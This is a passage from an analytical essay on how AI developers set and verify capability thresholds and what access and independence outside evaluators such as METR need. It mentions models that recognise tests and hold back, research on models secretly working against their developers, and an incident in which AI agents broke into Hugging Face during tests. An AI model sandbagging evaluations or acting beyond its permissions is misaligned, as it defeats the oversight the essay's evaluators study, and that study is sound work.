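The $100 billion profit test was precise, but it didn't measure the ability to do most valuable work. A company might earn that much from a narrow product, and a developer might earn nothing from a general system because it gave the system away.

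The 2028 target is vaguer than either. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means" at that point. If the developer writes the definition after seeing what its system can do, it can hardly miss the target, though a later definition could also be better because OpenAI may learn a lot about AI researchers before then.

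OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for some of this vagueness. It wrote in March 2025 that it now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If ability grows smoothly, any threshold is partly arbitrary. But a partly arbitrary threshold causes little trouble when everybody knows it in advance, as with the voting age.

### Changing the terms

Even a clear threshold loses much of its value if the developer can change what happens when a system crosses it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the abilities of its models to the precautions it takes. In the old policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic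 would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would continue and set the pace. It also said that tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The first argument is serious because if a company stops and its rivals carry on, a rival that took fewer precautions may build the dangerous system at almost the same time. But rivals were an obvious possibility when Anthropic made the pledge, and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. The new condition also requires someone to judge whether Anthropic's lead is significant. If Anthropic makes that judgment itself, outsiders still can't check whether the threshold has been met.

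The second argument supports improving the tests more than it supports weakening the consequences. An airline that can't tell whether an engine is safe normally doesn't use it. Anthropic could answer that its competitors are already going ahead, but that repeats the first argument.

An evaluator should also ask exactly what a developer has changed. The developer can move the threshold, change how it is measured, or change the consequences of reaching it. A developer that removes the consequences can truthfully say that it hasn't lowered the threshold. Anthropic announced its rewrite, so people could compare the two versions and object.

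### Evidence inside the company

Even honest developers would have to keep some evidence private. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies like Anthropic. Anyone checking the 26% figure would need to read records of unreleased research that competitors would want to see.

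Outsiders couldn't confirm the percentage even if Anthropic defined "leads" precisely enough to settle every borderline case, so verification is a separate problem from vagueness. Lean proofs don't have this problem because outsiders can check them.

More figures from the same internal source add less evidence than they seem to. If a developer reports that its agents did more work, used more computing and ran more experiments, all three figures may reflect a single increase in use. Evaluators could learn more from the full log of one task, including the failed attempts and every human correction.

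### Reasons to declare and reasons not to

A developer can gain by declaring a commercial milestone early, because investors and customers like to hear that a product has reached a new level. In June 2026, three months before it announced the research intern, OpenAI submitted a confidential filing for a possible stock-market debut, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Nothing shows that the filing influenced the announcement, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to want its own deadline met.

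The incentive reverses when the threshold marks a danger, because crossing it may oblige the developer to delay a product, pay for stronger security or explain itself to regulators. An evaluator should then worry that the tests are too easy to pass as "safe", or that the developer isn't looking very hard for signs of danger.

For AI that does AI research, both incentives apply to the same ability. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market debut, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. It also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors can therefore take a high score on the index as evidence that the plan is working. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company hoped to sell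 roughly $100 billion in shares and warned in the same prospectus that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control".

So Anthropic has reasons to report both that Claude leads much of its research and that progress hasn't doubled. Its published results fit these incentives, but they are also consistent with honest and correct measurement, since the calculation above shows that a 26% share needn't double the pace. An evaluator can use the incentives to decide which results to check more carefully, but can't conclude from them that a result is wrong.

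People inside one company can also want different things. At about the same time as OpenAI's intern announcement, Pachocki published a post warning that faster AI progress was creating new dangers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for developers to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A warning like this is more credible than a boast because OpenAI could lose money if people acted on it, though some readers may still suspect that it advertises the power of the company's technology.

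### The case for letting developers define thresholds

Developers know their systems best. They see failures that never reach the public, and they can test a model months before its release. When OpenAI's staff found that a harness was deleting their model's reasoning, they could diagnose the problem quickly because they knew how the model normally worked.

Outside standards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A law that relied on either test could have been outdated before it took effect.

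If developers didn't publish their own thresholds, outsiders might have nothing to check. No regulator had asked Anthropic how much of its research Claude leads. The index has defects, but it gives outsiders a specific claim to question, and other developers could copy it.

These are good reasons for developers to propose definitions and supply evidence, but much weaker reasons for them to assess their own results. An outside evaluator should do that, even if the developer knows the system best and defined the threshold.

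### What would help

The simplest remedy is to set the criteria in advance. In October 2025, OpenAI could have announced that its intern would have to complete 70 out of 100 three-day tasks, with at most an hour of human help on each. A year later, the spending figures would have been irrelevant to whether it had met the goal.

Criteria fixed in advance can still be wrong. The Daily Star compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Many of these bonds depend on a physical measurement that neither side controls. Jamaica's bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, despite serious damage, because the air pressure hadn't fallen far enough. It paid in full after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Anyone could see why the bond paid only after Melissa, but outsiders couldn't have seen the reasons for the AGI panel's decision in the same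 way. Even so, the bond's measurement didn't reflect the damage Beryl caused. A developer should therefore also set a date for reviewing its criteria, preferably before it knows how its next system will score.

A public record of changes would make these reviews easier to trust. It would show the old and new wording, the date, the reason, and whether any system's result would change. ARC Prize did part of this when it changed its human comparison and reported the effect on scores. Willison, by contrast, had to piece together the history of the AGI clause from old announcements, an archived web page and press reports. A record can't prevent a bad change, but it would make it harder for a developer to quietly lower a threshold just before its system reached it.

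The third remedy is to have someone other than the developer judge whether a threshold has been met. The October panel had this role, but it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That was enough to protect Microsoft from a premature declaration. With a dangerous threshold, the greater risk is that the developer doesn't disclose crossing it, in which case a panel that has to wait for a declaration would never meet. An outside judge of dangerous abilities needs the power to start an assessment itself, as well as access to the evidence.

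A judge also can't fix a bad definition. If the $100 billion test still applied, even the most independent panel would spend much of its time studying OpenAI's profit forecasts.

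## What independence and access would evaluators need?

Evaluators need enough access to check a claim and enough independence for other people to believe their findings. Access and independence are hard to combine. A doctor who finds a fault in a public chatbot has no obligations to the developer, but can see only the chatbot's replies. An evaluator inside the company may see its private data, but need permission to publish. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* argues for using both kinds of evaluator alongside the developer's own tests.

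### Levels of access

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. A Lean proof requires none, but most claims about a system require some.

| Access | A claim it can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released system can do what an ordinary adult can | Whether it failed a task or refused it |
| Early use, before release | The same claim, before the launch publicity | Whether the developer will change the system |
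| A version without refusals | The model has a skill that the public version withholds | Whether it recognised the test and held back |
| Reasoning records and logs | The AI system made a discovery without human ideas | What people did outside the logs |
| Internal data and staff | AI has sped up the developer's research | Whether others would read the evidence the same way |

Evaluators can find everyday failures that count against a claim of general intelligence using only public access, but they still need the developer to tolerate their testing. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* warns that companies can suspend the accounts of researchers who probe their models, often with no formal way to appeal.

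Evaluators may need the extra time that early access gives them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and kept testing it after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre found two security flaws that it first thought were useless to attackers. It later combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. A team with only two days might have reported that the product was safe.

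Refusals can make a capable model look weak. A model that refuses 60 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 40 scores 30%, although it solved 75% of the tasks it attempted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the two companies relaxed some of their safeguards to reduce this problem when they tested each other's public models in 2025.

A model that does not refuse requests may still behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a non-profit that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's inner workings. To assess a claim of discovery, evaluators also need the logs that make up a provenance record.

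### Checking a research speed-up from inside

Evaluators would need more than a public interface to tell whether Claude speeds up Anthropic's research. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measure, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining that question with Anthropic's internal data. METR had computing figures, interviews with staff and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

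METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the pace had risen 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

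The unreleased models affected the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

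Interviews and polls were much less useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. The figure could also be true without the company moving 12 times as fast. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as ever, the overall speed-up is

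1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

The report is directly relevant to Anthropic's danger threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings and thought Anthropic had probably crossed it already. That seems plausible, but a range that starts at 1.3 can't establish that. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy.

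But readers can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR's independence therefore matters more here than it would for a published proof.

### Conditions of independence

Developers usually choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency. A body that assigned evaluators to developers would remove that incentive, and rotating the evaluators would keep the two sides from becoming too close.

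Funding creates a similar problem. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations, though it accepts free use of models from the companies it assesses, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This is much better than charging a fee, but a developer could still withdraw access that METR needs. Not every evaluator can find donors. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said the field needs "a viable business model".

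The evaluator should also be free to publish. Developers can reasonably ask to see a draft first, to correct factual mistakes and point out trade secrets, but the contract should give them a fixed time to reply and limit redactions to named categories. The evaluator should be able to say where the redactions are and whether they affect the conclusion. Otherwise, a company could remove the most damaging findings, and readers would think the results were better than they were.

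These terms are really tested when an evaluator reports a negative finding. In May 2026, METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The reviewers objected that Anthropic's staff survey was small and badly framed, and they thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access in August, and METR then found a speed-up of that kind. This is only one case, but it is evidence that criticism didn't end the relationship.

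Employees need protection as well, because they often know where the problems are. In October, OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the remaining staff may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

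### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows why these terms should be public from the start. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark hadn't known about OpenAI's funding.

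In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, which was lower than OpenAI's own result from December. The gap doesn't prove anything improper, because OpenAI had used a different set of problems, probably more computing, and a different version of the model.

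Epoch AI responded by setting aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. It also began describing OpenAI's funding and access alongside the benchmark, and promised contributors clearer information in future. These were sensible changes, but 50 problems are only enough to detect a large gap between a model's scores on the shared problems and on the others. If a model solves a quarter of the 50, its true rate could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. So a model that scored 30% on the shared problems and 25% on the others wouldn't look suspicious, even if it had gained a little from OpenAI's access.

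*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of access concentrate on the developer's secrets and neglect the evaluator's. An evaluator who runs a held-out test on the developer's computers may reveal the questions to the developer. The contract should specify who can read the questions and when they must be deleted.

### Evaluators inside the companies

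On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The offers followed a series of attacks by AI agents during tests, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published conditions for such arrangements. Dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists among the main demands that evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces as the company's own assessors. The coalition also wants evaluators to have a direct line to the company's board, freedom to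 publish and protection from retaliation, and it wants each company to admit evaluators with different specialities.

Anthropic came fairly close to this in October, when it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations. The table covers the arrangements with a defined task.

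| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; METR may publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, after redactions |
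| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

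OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company can approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they talk to. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired employees, called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise". OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

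Under a contract rule quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it could also keep out inconvenient facts. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

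Access is of little use unless evaluators have enough time to examine what they are given. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

These assignments all concern safety. None involves assessing whether Astra is AGI or whether OpenAI's "research intern" can do an intern's work, although the same access would help evaluators answer both questions.

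### A standards body and the law

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a permanent body to test the most advanced models. Independent technical experts would run it, leading AI companies would fund it, and developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Company funding is less of a problem in such a scheme because developers pay whether or not they like the results.

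Developers would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before developers could offer them in the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* explains that a set of benchmarks would define which models count as "frontier", so faulty benchmark questions could determine who has to comply. The article also casts doubt on whether Chinese companies would accept an American body.

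In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to create a testing body, Mediafax reported. The companies had apparently not launched it by early December. The body would test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so launching it wouldn't give anyone the job of judging AGI.

The law does little to fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model. In September, California's governor signed two laws, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a group of experts was still considering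 whether to require embedded evaluators and was due to report in November. These rules are about safety, and a developer can call its system AGI without triggering any of them.

### Designing a panel

A panel should assess a claim of AGI, because the assessment combines test results with a judgement about the definition. For the definition in OpenAI's charter, the members could be a labour economist, a psychologist who designs tests, a machine learning researcher, a statistician and someone who manages the kind of work in question. The economist might notice that the tests leave out care work, and the psychologist might notice that people and the AI system received different instructions.

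Suppose each of the five members is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If a panel's five members are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, and four of the members add no accuracy. If they think alike in half of the cases and independently in the other half, the figure is about 77%.

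Real panel members make the same errors because they read the same evidence. If a developer gives them a log with the failures removed, all five may be misled, and adding ten more members wouldn't help much. Members from one field may also share assumptions, as critics could say of the physicists who vouched for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof.

Panel members can also influence one another. If the most famous member speaks first, the others may drop their doubts. Each member should therefore write down a judgement, with reasons and a probability, before any discussion. The panel can then exchange these notes anonymously, argue about them and vote. Keeping the first judgements would show whether discussion changed minds through new evidence or only produced agreement.

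The panel also has to state its decision rule before it sees the results. The choice of rule has a large effect, even with the same five independent members.

| Votes needed to confirm a claim | Chance of confirming a true claim | Chance of confirming a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates false confirmations but rejects most true claims. Four votes out of five seems reasonable for an announcement of AGI, because a developer whose claim fails can return with better evidence. For a dangerous ability, acting on two votes, or even one, would be safer, since missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

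If a claim falls short, the verdict should be "not shown", because the panel may have lacked evidence. Dissenting members should publish their reasons. For example, if two of five members voted no because they wanted a test of physical work, readers can decide whether physical work matters to them. The panel should also name its members before it starts, unlike the panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

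### What developers object to

Developers worry most about protecting their secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good reason to withhold research methods from the public, but a weaker one for withholding them from a second evaluator, who could read the full evidence and say whether METR's conclusions follow.

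Security is a much weaker objection to openness when the claim is about general intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the conflict between openness and security is likely to matter less for abilities that aren't dangerous. A developer can let outsiders test whether its model can learn an office job in three weeks without revealing dangerous information.

Access also creates a security risk, because each additional person who has it could leak or steal something. Anthropic limits this risk by having METR work on company hardware and denying it access to customer data and model architecture. Evaluators can test most claims about ability without a copy of the model, by sending it tasks and reading its logs while it stays on the developer's machines.

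Testing is inexpensive by the industry's standards. Epoch AI's attempts on 68 open mathematical problems cost a little over $220,000, and a comparison with several hundred paid professionals might cost a few million dollars. Skilled evaluators are harder to find than funding. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if a rule required deep assessments of every new model, there would soon be too few qualified people to do them.

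Developers also fear delay, since a month is a long time when competitors release new models every few weeks. Tests for dangerous abilities are partly meant to delay release. But evaluating a claim of AGI or discovery needn't hold up the product, because the developer can release the model on schedule and wait for the panel's verdict before making the claim.
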